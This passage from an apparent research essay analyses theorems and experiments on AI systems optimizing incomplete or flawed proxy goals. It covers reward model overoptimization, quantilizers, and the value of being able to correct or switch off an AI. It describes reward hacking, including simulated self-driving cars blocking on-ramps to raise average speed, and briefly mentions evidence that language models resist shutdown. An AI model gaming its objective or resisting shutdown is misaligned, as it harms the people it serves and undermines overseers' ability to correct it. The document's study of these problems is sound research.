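$$2^x + 2^y \le 20,$$

so each additional unit of either costs twice as much as the one before. Neither can fall below zero. The best state has $x = y \approx 3.32$, for a total of about 6.64. An AI that counts only happiness lets beauty fall to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25. The total is then also 4.25, or 64% of the best.

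The next table shows how the result would change with other lower bounds on beauty. Neth gives only the result for a lower bound of zero, and the other rows come from the same formula.

| Lower bound on beauty | Final happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the second row and the last, the AI gives up 100 units of beauty for about 0.07 units of happiness. Lower bounds of −1,000 or −1,000,000 would lead to correspondingly lower totals, which is the unlimited loss in the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present their recommendation system as an instance of the theorem, but it can't produce this result. The squares of its attributes count toward the resource limit, so negative attributes use up resources, and the system would leave the missing attributes at zero however low their bounds were.

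### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why optimizing a proxy goes badly. One problem is that the theorem applies only if lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. In the happiness and beauty example with lower bounds of zero, the AI reduces the total from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), so people end up worse off. If the world starts at (2, 2), the AI raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so people end up better off even though they lose all beauty. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

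The other problem is that the compactness condition excludes every value function with a floor. If no state can be worth less than some amount $m$, then every state that satisfies the resource constraint is worth at least $m$. The condition ignores lower bounds on attributes, so an attribute can always fall further, which makes the set of these states unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth considers this exclusion implausible, since a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He adds that unbounded value functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

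His objection matters a great deal for comparisons with extinction. An arbitrarily large loss means that value can fall without limit, so the theorem describes futures that may be arbitrarily worse than extinction. It doesn't apply to the AI that leaves understanding out of its goal if the worst possible level of understanding is that nobody knows anything. Assessing that AI requires the earlier theorem that understanding falls to its lower bound, and a judgment about how bad such a world would be.

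### Two conditions about balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that express this judgment more directly. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has at least one uncounted attribute above its lower bound. An AI that maximizes the proxy pushes all uncounted attributes to their lower bounds, so it can't reach a best state. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed supply of resources, where a fair settlement would be unlikely to leave all the unrepresented people with nothing.

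Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some uncounted attribute be above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its bound be worse than today's world. If the condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than if the AI had done nothing. In Neth's example, it holds for a start at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails for a start at (2, 2).

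Each condition has its own measure of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state the AI brings about, or 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 in the example. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of the AI's state. It is 1.75 for a start at (3, 3) and −0.25, which is a gain, for a start at (2, 2).

The share of the future's potential that survives depends on ideal loss, which is the shortfall from the best possible total. This loss can be large even when people end up much better off than they started, if an AI has far more resources than people have now. Suppose the limit in Neth's constraint is 20,000 instead of 20. The best total is then about 26.6, while an AI that ignores beauty reaches about 14.3. From a start at (3, 3), people gain more than 8 units but miss out on more than 12. They could reasonably feel that the AI had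 improved their lives enormously, even though it had given up nearly half of the best possible total.

With so many resources, Actual Balance no longer holds in the additive case, because enough happiness makes up for a total lack of beauty. But if value is the product of happiness and beauty, a world without beauty is worth nothing at any level of wealth, which makes it worse than today's world, worth 9 at (3, 3). Whether growing wealth can compensate for an omission therefore depends on whether the missing item is a gate, like consciousness in the earlier examples, or a separate good.

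Neth counts it as an advantage that neither condition requires a precise numerical scale of value. Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best, so they can't determine how large a loss is. Neth considers a value function $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$, which ranks every state exactly as $x + y$ does but stays between 0 and 1. It gives the best state in his original example a value of about 0.999 and the AI's state about 0.986. If a world with neither happiness nor beauty is as good as extinction, the AI preserves about 97% of the value, compared with 64% on the additive function. With either function, both conditions hold for a start at (3, 3). Someone who accepts the conditions has good reason to expect some loss, but needs a view about how value grows with happiness and beauty before concluding that the loss is large.

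### What permanence takes away

Both papers propose ways to benefit from an incomplete goal, and most of these require that people can still change the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off at regular intervals. In the worst case, the AI might destroy a huge amount of an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. They therefore consider an efficient AI, which may lower uncounted attributes as a side effect but never without purpose (supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, 2020).

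People can then benefit from a series of incomplete goals. They first tell the AI to pursue the most sensitive attributes, those where resources currently do the most good. For small enough changes, any progress toward that goal also increases human value. When other attributes become more sensitive, people write a new goal. This requires that the AI not change the world faster than people can react.

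Neth's happiness and beauty example can illustrate the difference that permanence makes. Suppose the world starts with 1 unit of happiness and 4 of beauty, a total of 5. Happiness is scarce and easy to produce, so people build an efficient AI that counts only happiness. The AI first uses spare resources to raise happiness to 2, bringing the total to 6. It then trades beauty for happiness, and the total peaks at 6.64 when both reach 3.32. Stopping it there would leave people with the best feasible state, but if they can't, it continues until beauty is gone and the total has fallen to 4.25, below the original 5.

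Writing the right series of proxies requires measurements of every attribute and its sensitivity, and people who had those might not need a proxy at all. As a less demanding remedy, Neth suggests that people could watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, stop the AI when things get worse, and then try to build a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, and people may notice the damage late if its effects are delayed. It also requires an AI that lets people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though he thinks it's unclear how much of this is role-play.

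A permanent goal rules out both remedies, so the search for missing values has to happen before lock-in. Neth's ideal loss is the most value worth giving up to find and use the true goal instead of optimizing the proxy. In his example, people should be willing to give up as much as 2.39 units, more than a third of the best total, to include beauty before the goal becomes permanent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest one remedy that could still work after lock-in, because designers would build it into the AI beforehand: requiring the AI to keep every uncounted attribute at its current level. In Neth's example, an AI that kept beauty at 3 would raise happiness to about 3.58, for a total of 6.58, or 99% of the best. If happiness and beauty both started at 2, an AI that kept beauty there would still reach a total of 6, or 90%.

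But this rule requires the AI to recognize and protect things that its goal doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the list of those things is long and unknown. The rule also freezes the uncounted attributes at levels that suited a poorer world. With the limit of 20,000, an AI that kept beauty at 3 would reach a total of about 17.3, or 65% of the best possible total, compared with 54% if it let beauty fall to zero. The rule helps more if value is a product, since it preserves about 24% of the best possible value instead of nothing.

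### Speed, competition and likelihood

The theorems assume that the AI optimizes without limit, and Neth emphasizes that they describe only where it ends up, not how fast it gets there. This is a serious limitation when people can still correct the goal, because they may replace it long before the damage occurs, but it matters less when the goal is permanent. If an AI took 10,000 years to eliminate beauty from a civilization that lasted a million years, that civilization would have no beauty for 99% of its history.

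An AI that stopped slightly short of its maximum could do much less damage. In Neth's example, an efficient AI that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty can raise happiness to 4 without giving up any beauty, for a total of 6. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness requires giving up both units of beauty. An AI that stopped at 94% of the highest possible happiness would therefore keep all the beauty. This is one reason Neth thinks using a proxy might be fine as long as nobody optimizes it too hard.

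The results depend just as much on competition for resources. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* argues that competition should be normal in any system where people keep looking for improvements. They first make the changes that benefit everything. Once those run out, they can improve one thing only at the expense of another, so an optimizer that pursues a single objective has to harm something else. An AI with complete control and centuries to work would presumably run out of changes that benefit everything too.

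Even then, an attribute missing from the AI's goals partly survives if it helps produce what the AI wants. Suppose that beauty inspires people to work, so that each unit of beauty adds 4 to the limit of 20 in Neth's constraint. An AI that counts only happiness would then keep beauty at about 2.5, because any less would leave fewer resources for happiness. The total would be about 7.1 out of a possible 8.4, or 84%. The original theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that more of any attribute always leaves fewer resources for the rest.

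The theorems also don't show how likely an AI is to have a subset proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results apply to every goal that omits something, but they assume the omission. Grace's point about faces suggests that an AI trained on many examples would seldom give an important value no weight at all. But a small weight may not help. In Neth's original example, an AI that gives beauty some weight, but less than one-nineteenth of the weight it gives happiness, strictly speaking has a tradeoff proxy, yet it behaves exactly like an AI that ignores beauty. Once beauty reaches zero, restoring a little of it would reduce happiness by one-nineteenth as much, and the AI gives beauty too little weight to make that trade.

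## Theorems about goals with small errors

An AI that gives beauty too little weight to affect its choices has made a large error about beauty. The simplest formal result about goals with small errors supports the optimists. It generalizes the earlier example with errors of at most 0.01. If an AI's score for every possible future is within $e$ of the true value, the future it chooses is worth at most $2e$ less than the best one available.

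### Errors that are small everywhere

As before, $f$ is human value and $g$ is the AI's goal. Let $x^*$ be the best future by human values and $\hat{x}$ the one that scores highest on $g$. Then

$$f(\hat{x}) \ge g(\hat{x}) - e \ge g(x^*) - e \ge f(x^*) - 2e.$$

The first and last steps hold because no score is off by more than $e$. The middle step holds because $\hat{x}$ scores at least as high on $g$ as any other future.

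With $e = 0.01$, the AI can lose almost the full 0.02. Suppose the best future is worth 0.800 and the AI scores it at 0.790. Another future is worth 0.781, and the AI scores it at 0.791. The AI picks the second one and loses 0.019.

The guarantee holds even when the AI's scores are somewhat imprecise. If the best available future is worth 1, an AI that scores every future within 0.05 of its true value brings about a near-best future. An AI that scores every future within 0.25 of its true value still brings about a mostly-great one, however hard it optimizes.

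The proof also shows which errors matter. The loss is at most the amount by which the AI overrates the future it chooses plus the amount by which it underrates the best future. An AI could score every terrible future far too low without any loss, but overrating a single future can ruin the outcome, as at the railway junction.

A reader of Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) used this bound to argue that proxies cause trouble because they generalize badly, not because they are approximate. Harmful proxies are close to the true goal in one region but not outside it. In a well-known story, the British offered a reward for dead snakes to reduce the number of snakes, and people started farming snakes. The number of dead snakes was a fair measure of progress only while all the snakes were wild.

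Nobody knows how to give an AI a goal that is nearly right about every possible future. Designers can check a sample of futures and estimate how often large errors occur, but the bound depends on the largest error. Changing the score of one future can raise the largest error from 0.01 to 1 while barely changing the average error. The reader also doubted that a person's values always have clear implications in situations far outside their experience. If even long reflection would not settle how good some future is, the AI's error about it is undefined, and the bound doesn't apply.

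### One wrong score in a finite world

Cross and colleagues study weaker guarantees. They work out which tests of similarity to human values, applied before deployment, would keep out disastrous goals.

Their definition of an optimizer covers every method of search that meets the conditions on $k$ described earlier. The rule that multiplies probabilities by $e^{kg(x)}$ qualifies, and so does a system that jumps straight to a top-scoring outcome. A goal is $\eta$-catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every initial distribution,

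$$\limsup_{k \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_k[f(x)] \le \eta,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k[f(x)]$ is expected human value at optimizing power $k$. In other words, strong enough optimization holds expected human value down to about $\eta$ or less, whatever method the AI uses. If $\eta$ is the lowest value the world can have, the goal is simply catastrophic. The definition is demanding, because a goal doesn't count as $\eta$-catastrophic if even one method of search would keep expected value well above $\eta$.

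In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, and both $f$ and $g$ run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best imaginable. The AI's goal passes the test if it differs from human values in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states, however large the differences are. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic goal can pass once $\beta$ allows one wrong state. Changing the worst state's score to 1 in the human value function produces such a goal. The new function matches human values in every other state, but its only maximum is the state people consider worst.

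The railway junction has four states, so $\beta = 1/4$ allows one error. The table shows the values from Cross and colleagues, plus a variant in the last column.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Catastrophic AI | AI with a harmless error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

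Both AIs are badly wrong about the crash and right about everything else. Under strong optimization, one always causes the crash, while the other never does because it still ranks the crash below letting both trains go straight. A test that only counts the states an AI misjudges can't distinguish them.

The test also becomes impractical as the world grows, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A yard with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, and researchers would have to establish that the AI is right about all of them to rule out every catastrophic goal.

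The result is milder if people consider some states perfect. The AI can't score any state above 1, so a perfect state that it scores correctly gets the highest possible score, and some optimizers would choose it. A catastrophic goal therefore has to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other, provided that human value takes at least three different levels. If a tenth of all states were perfect, such a goal would have to be wrong about more than a tenth of all states.

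This protection is limited. An AI that gives both a perfect state and a terrible state the top score doesn't have a catastrophic goal by this definition, but it may still choose the terrible state. The protection also depends on the ceiling on the AI's scores. If the AI could score a terrible state at 1.1, one error would again be enough to make its goal catastrophic.

### A thin spike at the worst state

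In the second model, the world varies continuously, and its state is a point in $[0,1]^n$, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. Both value functions are continuous and reach 0 and 1 somewhere. Researchers sample states at random and require the probability that the AI's score is off by more than $\alpha$ to be below $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.001$, for example, the AI's score must be within 0.05 of the true value on more than 99.9% of sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, and whatever people value, some catastrophic goal passes the test.

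The proof shows how to build such a goal. For the test just described, it starts with the human value function and trims it so that no state scores above 0.975 or below 0.025. This changes no score by more than 0.025, which is within the tolerance. It then adds a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and a thin dip to 0 elsewhere so that the goal still uses the whole scale. If the spike and dip are thin enough, random samples almost never land in them. But only the tip of the spike scores 1, so strong optimization leads to the worst state.

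Checking the worst state directly would not help much, because a goal could score that state correctly and still have its spike at a nearby state where human value is barely higher.

Cross and colleagues concede that this goal is not particularly natural. It would be strange for a learned goal to jump from 0 to 1 between almost identical states. Suppose instead that the AI's error changes gradually, by at most 0.1 for every 0.01 of distance. If the error reaches 1 at the worst state, it must exceed 0.05 everywhere within a distance of 0.095 from that state. In one dimension, that region covers at least 9.5% of all states, so even a small sample would probably reveal the error. In 100 dimensions, the same region takes up less than one part in $10^{72}$ of the space. This calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests that in a world with many dimensions, an error can extend a good distance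 in every direction and still almost never appear in a random sample.

The stronger the optimizer, the less the spike's rarity prevents it from being found. In a two-outcome example, an excellent outcome scores 0.975, and the tip of the spike scores 1 but is initially a million times less probable. Under the $e^{kg(x)}$ rule, they become equally probable at $k = \ln(1{,}000{,}000)/0.025 \approx 553$. If the tip is another million times rarer, the required $k$ only doubles. It is unclear whether any real system could search that well, but an AI that controls the whole future would have a long time to try.

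### Getting the exchange rates wrong

Neth suggested that proxies that count every attribute but simplify how the attributes combine also deserve study. Cross and colleagues' third model covers these tradeoff proxies. Like the restaurant AI, an AI with such a goal ends at an efficient state, where more of one attribute means less of another.

Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible states are bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some efficient state is worth $\eta$ or less. The worst case is thus the efficient state that people value least. They show that every efficient state scores highest under some tradeoff proxy. Since no possible state improves on an efficient state in one attribute without being worse in another, one can draw a surface through the efficient state that touches no other possible state. That state scores highest under a goal that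 gives every point on the surface the same score and increases with each attribute.

In one of their examples, true value is $2a + b$ and the AI's goal is $a + 2b$. They point out that the result depends on which combinations of $a$ and $b$ are possible. If the efficient states lie on the straight line $a + b = 1$, people would choose all $a$, which is worth 2, while the AI would choose all $b$, which is worth 1, or half as much. If the efficient states lie on the quarter circle $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, the best choice is worth about 2.24 and the AI's choice is worth about 1.79, or 80% as much.

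The next table repeats this calculation for other weights. In each row, people give $a$ the larger weight and $b$ a weight of 1, and the AI swaps the two weights. The percentages depend on the assumption that a world with neither $a$ nor $b$ has the same value as extinction.

| Larger weight | Share kept on the straight line | Share kept on the quarter circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
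| 1.1 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 1.01 | 99% | 99.995% |

In the last row, the AI on the straight line builds a world with no $a$, although people would have chosen a world with only $a$. Yet the loss is only about 1%, because people value the two things almost equally. The AI's scores on this line are off by at most 0.01, so by the $2e$ bound it can lose at most 0.02.

An error about how values combine can be much worse than an error about their weights. Suppose true value is $\sqrt{ab}$, so each item is worthless without the other, and the efficient states again lie on the straight line. The best choice is half of each, worth 0.5. An AI that multiplies the items but gets the weights badly wrong, with the goal $a^{0.2}b^{0.8}$, chooses 0.2 of $a$ and 0.8 of $b$ and keeps 80% of the value. An AI that adds them with nearly equal weights, with the goal $a + 1.01b$, chooses only $b$ and keeps none of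 the value. Products don't meet the theorem's exact conditions, because increasing one factor adds nothing when the other is zero, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the theorem.

Tradeoff proxies seldom push human value to the lowest possible level. They can do so only if the worst possible state is efficient. This requires a possible state that is neither better nor worse than any other in every respect, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural. Usually some states are worse than others in every respect, and an AI with a tradeoff proxy avoids them. If every efficient future is mostly-great, the AI will bring about a mostly-great future whatever weights it uses.

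That condition is stronger than it may seem. If the attributes are the satisfaction of individual people, for instance, an AI with a tradeoff proxy would care about everyone but favor some over others. One efficient future might give nearly everything to a single person.

### How likely a catastrophic goal is

These theorems prove that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues emphasize this, and they expect that the most natural goals to pass a strong test would be well aligned. Their model contains no assumptions about which goals training tends to produce, so it can't be used to calculate the probability of a catastrophic one.

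The railway yard with 20 switches shows how much those assumptions matter. Suppose the AI is right about 99.99% of the settings and wrong about the remaining 105, and that the best setting is worth 0.9. If each wrong score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, it has a 10% chance of exceeding 0.9. But the chance that none of the 105 does is $0.9^{105}$, or about 0.002%, so a strong optimizer will almost certainly choose a setting it has overrated. If the wrong scores are instead all within 0.05 of the truth, the AI can't lose more than 0.1, even though its error rate is the same.

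One natural assumption is a simplicity prior, which halves a goal's probability for every extra bit in its shortest description. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions, and a goal with a spike at the worst state sounds more complicated than one without. But the length of a description depends on the language or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A catastrophic goal might take a million bits to describe in one language, but someone could design another in which a single symbol stands for it, making it one of the most probable goals.

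Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be enormous for a badly chosen pair. The choice of language can therefore make the probability of any goal under a simplicity prior as high or as low as one likes. Cross and colleagues conclude that a useful estimate would need a stronger assumption about which language matches the biases of a real training process.

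Even an ordinary language doesn't clearly favor the safe goal. Once a description of human values exists, adding "except that the worst state scores 1" takes only a few more words. If this exception takes 20 bits, the goal that includes it is about a million times less probable than the correct one. But there could be half a million exceptions of that length, and together they would be about half as probable as the correct goal. It is still unknown how many of them are harmful.

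Dovetail, Cross and colleagues' research group, takes a middle position in its research note *Formalizing the fragility of values*. The group grants that small changes usually have small effects. For example, if human values behave like a smooth bowl-shaped function, slightly changing its parameters moves the best outcome only slightly. But reversing the function's sign is also a small change to its description, and it leads to the worst outcome. The group believes that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate goals AI systems would acquire in practice would end in catastrophe under plausible amounts of optimization, and that another non-trivial fraction would turn out well. It doesn't settle how large either fraction is, but says further mathematical work could make this belief more exact.

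### Optimizing less hard

Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to limit optimization pressure. They recommend quantilizers, the milder optimizers described earlier, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a distribution $P$ of ordinary actions, such as those a competent person might take, and picks from the top-scoring fraction $q$ in proportion to each action's probability under $P$. An action $x$ above the cutoff thus has probability $P(x)/q$. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines quantilizers so that actions exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability.

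No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $P$. If $c(x) \ge 0$ is the harm an action does and $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \le \sum_x \frac{P(x)}{q}\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of actions does at most 100 times as much expected harm as ordinary behavior. If ordinary behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. The bound holds even if nobody can say in advance which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the choice is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

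This protects well against spikes, as long as ordinary behavior seldom leads to them. It does little about errors that affect many ordinary actions. If ordinary actions are spread evenly along the earlier straight line, with true value $2a + b$ and the goal $a + 2b$, they are worth 1.5 on average. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth gets 1.05, hardly better than the 1 that a full optimizer gets, so people would have done better without any optimization.

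Quantilizers also give up value when the goal is right, because they can't do better than the best ordinary actions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimization for this reason, arguing that it restricts all of a system's planning and execution and is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. The loss could be very large for an AI that steers the whole future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's best feasible future lies at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things might go. An AI that picked at random from the top 1% of those futures would usually fall short of that percentile, even with a perfect goal.

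Designers also have to choose $P$ and $q$. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy distribution of actions would come from, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it gains experience. Both problems are harder for a permanent system. Records of how people act today would be a poor guide to ordinary action in a civilization a million years old, and nobody could replace them after lock-in.

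A permanent quantilizer would also make a great many choices. If each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 choices is about 63%. If ordinary behavior has a one-in-a-million chance per choice, the probability over the same number of choices is about 1%.

To avoid this accumulation, the AI could quantilize only once, over complete plans for the future. The bound would then cover everything that follows, but it is informative only if the fraction of ordinary plans that end in disaster is smaller than $q$. If 5% of ordinary plans end in disaster, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% has no useful guarantee, since 100 times 5% is more than 100%. One that draws from the top half has at most a 10% chance of disaster, but it hardly optimizes.

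A quantilizer might also build a full optimizer with the same flawed goal. People sometimes build machines that optimize harder than they do, so $P$ may include this action. If one ordinary action in 1,000 builds such an optimizer, and these actions score very high, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% takes one of them with a probability of 10%. Cross and colleagues suggest that people could more easily control or redirect a quantilizer when they discover a flaw in its goal. That advantage disappears once nobody can change the goal, so the quantilizer's limits on optimization would have to be permanent too.

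## Experiments on trained systems with imperfect objectives

Researchers can also train real systems on flawed goals and measure how well those systems achieve the true goal. Most of these experiments concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgment because it learns from limited data.

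### A true score that rises and then falls

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

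Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model. For both methods, they measured optimization by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one, in units called nats. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers moves it about 6 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 moves it about 10.

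Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the original model's average gold score be 0. The gold scores closely followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization pulls it down. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Past those points, the formulas imply that people would be better off with the untrained model and that the loss grows without limit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

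Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In the best-of-$n$ formula, halving $\beta$ while $\alpha$ stays the same doubles both the highest gain and the distance at which it occurs. More feedback also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

If a proxy's score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore think the gold score fell because the proxies became less reliable as the answers became more unusual. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when the answers are already far too long. Carlsmith's argument about extremal Goodhart relies on the same kind of breakdown.

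Their formula also gives a rough estimate of what is lost by making a goal permanent. Suppose people replace the reward model several times during training, each time with one that has learned from fresh feedback. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up, then $k$ rounds increase the final gain from reinforcement learning by $\beta d \ln k$ compared with one round, which is all a permanent goal gets. At the distance where a single reward model has lost everything it gained, two rounds would give about 1.9 times the single model's best result, and four rounds would give about 3.8 times. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes an analysis in which repeated retraining slowed the decline, but each round helped less than the last.

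### Later measurements

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. Some training methods adjust the language model directly from people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used as the measure of true quality.

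Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Each proxy's best achievable gold score grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, but growth proportional to $M$ fitted badly.

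They also derived an upper limit from a simple model in which the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true value is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

With $p = 1$ and plenty of optimization, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit from about $3.8\sigma$ to about $5.2\sigma$. Optimizing beyond what the feedback supports can't raise the limit and may make the outcome worse.

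Testing a proxy before deployment by checking how often it agrees with the truth can mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave it immediately. On a fixed set of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge that had learned from Reddit votes. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, writers trained with the immediate judges were rated higher by the gold judge.

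It is uncertain which kind of judge held up better as a training target, because the gold judge also answered immediately and may have shared some of the immediate judges' biases. A different model preferred the stories from writers trained against the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 pairs. But a judge's accuracy on ordinary stories clearly did not determine how well it would hold up when writers were trained against it.

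Even the highly rated stories had a flaw that the ratings missed. In one setting, 94% of the stories that a writer produced at its peak began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others start identically. This resembles Yudkowsky's future without boredom on a very small scale. Each story scores well, but variety disappears because the objective doesn't measure it.

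These experiments gave conflicting results on whether more capable systems reach the harmful stage sooner. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues, using reasoning judges, found that the gold rating of their largest writer peaked after about 130 training steps and that of the next largest after about 320, while the two smallest kept improving until near the end of training.

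### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain why the outcome of strongly optimizing a proxy depends so much on how rare its extreme errors are. They write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of increasingly large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed in this sense, and human height is light-tailed.

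Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an AI picks at random from all outcomes that score at least some minimum. In the table, the light-tailed error follows the same normal distribution as true value. The heavy-tailed error exceeds any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^2$. Both errors are independent of true value.

| Minimum proxy score | Average true value with light-tailed error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
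|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5 | about 0.2 |
| 100 | about 50 | about 0.02 |

When the error is light-tailed, a very high score usually reflects both high value and favorable error, so stronger selection produces more value. When the error is heavy-tailed, nearly every very high score is due to a huge error, so selecting on the score is almost the same as choosing at random.

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They also examine the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the trained model close to the original. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score while barely differing from the original model and producing no more true value than it does. Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally produces an outcome with an extremely high score. Moving a thousandth of the probability to an outcome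 that scores a million raises the average score by about 1,000.

In the "catastrophic Goodhart" theorems, despite the name, the true value only returns to its starting level. That level is a useful answer for a chatbot, but for an AI that searches all possible arrangements of matter, it could be as worthless as the random outcome in Carlsmith's argument.

The encouraging result for light-tailed errors requires the error to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent, for instance when error and value compete for the same resources, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Value can then fall as the score rises, even without heavy tails.

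Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two small open reward models are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text with each model, and another 16,000 sequences from a chatbot with the larger model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one of the tests was ambiguous. They also used an algorithm to search for text with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

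### Proxies that work only under ordinary behavior

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts an objective as a proxy only if it correlates with the true objective under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It defines reward hacking as optimizing that proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy gets.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars helped regulate traffic. The true objective was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When strongly optimized for the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

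Laidlaw and colleagues also trained systems on the true objective, so readers can compare the damage with the improvement that was available. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

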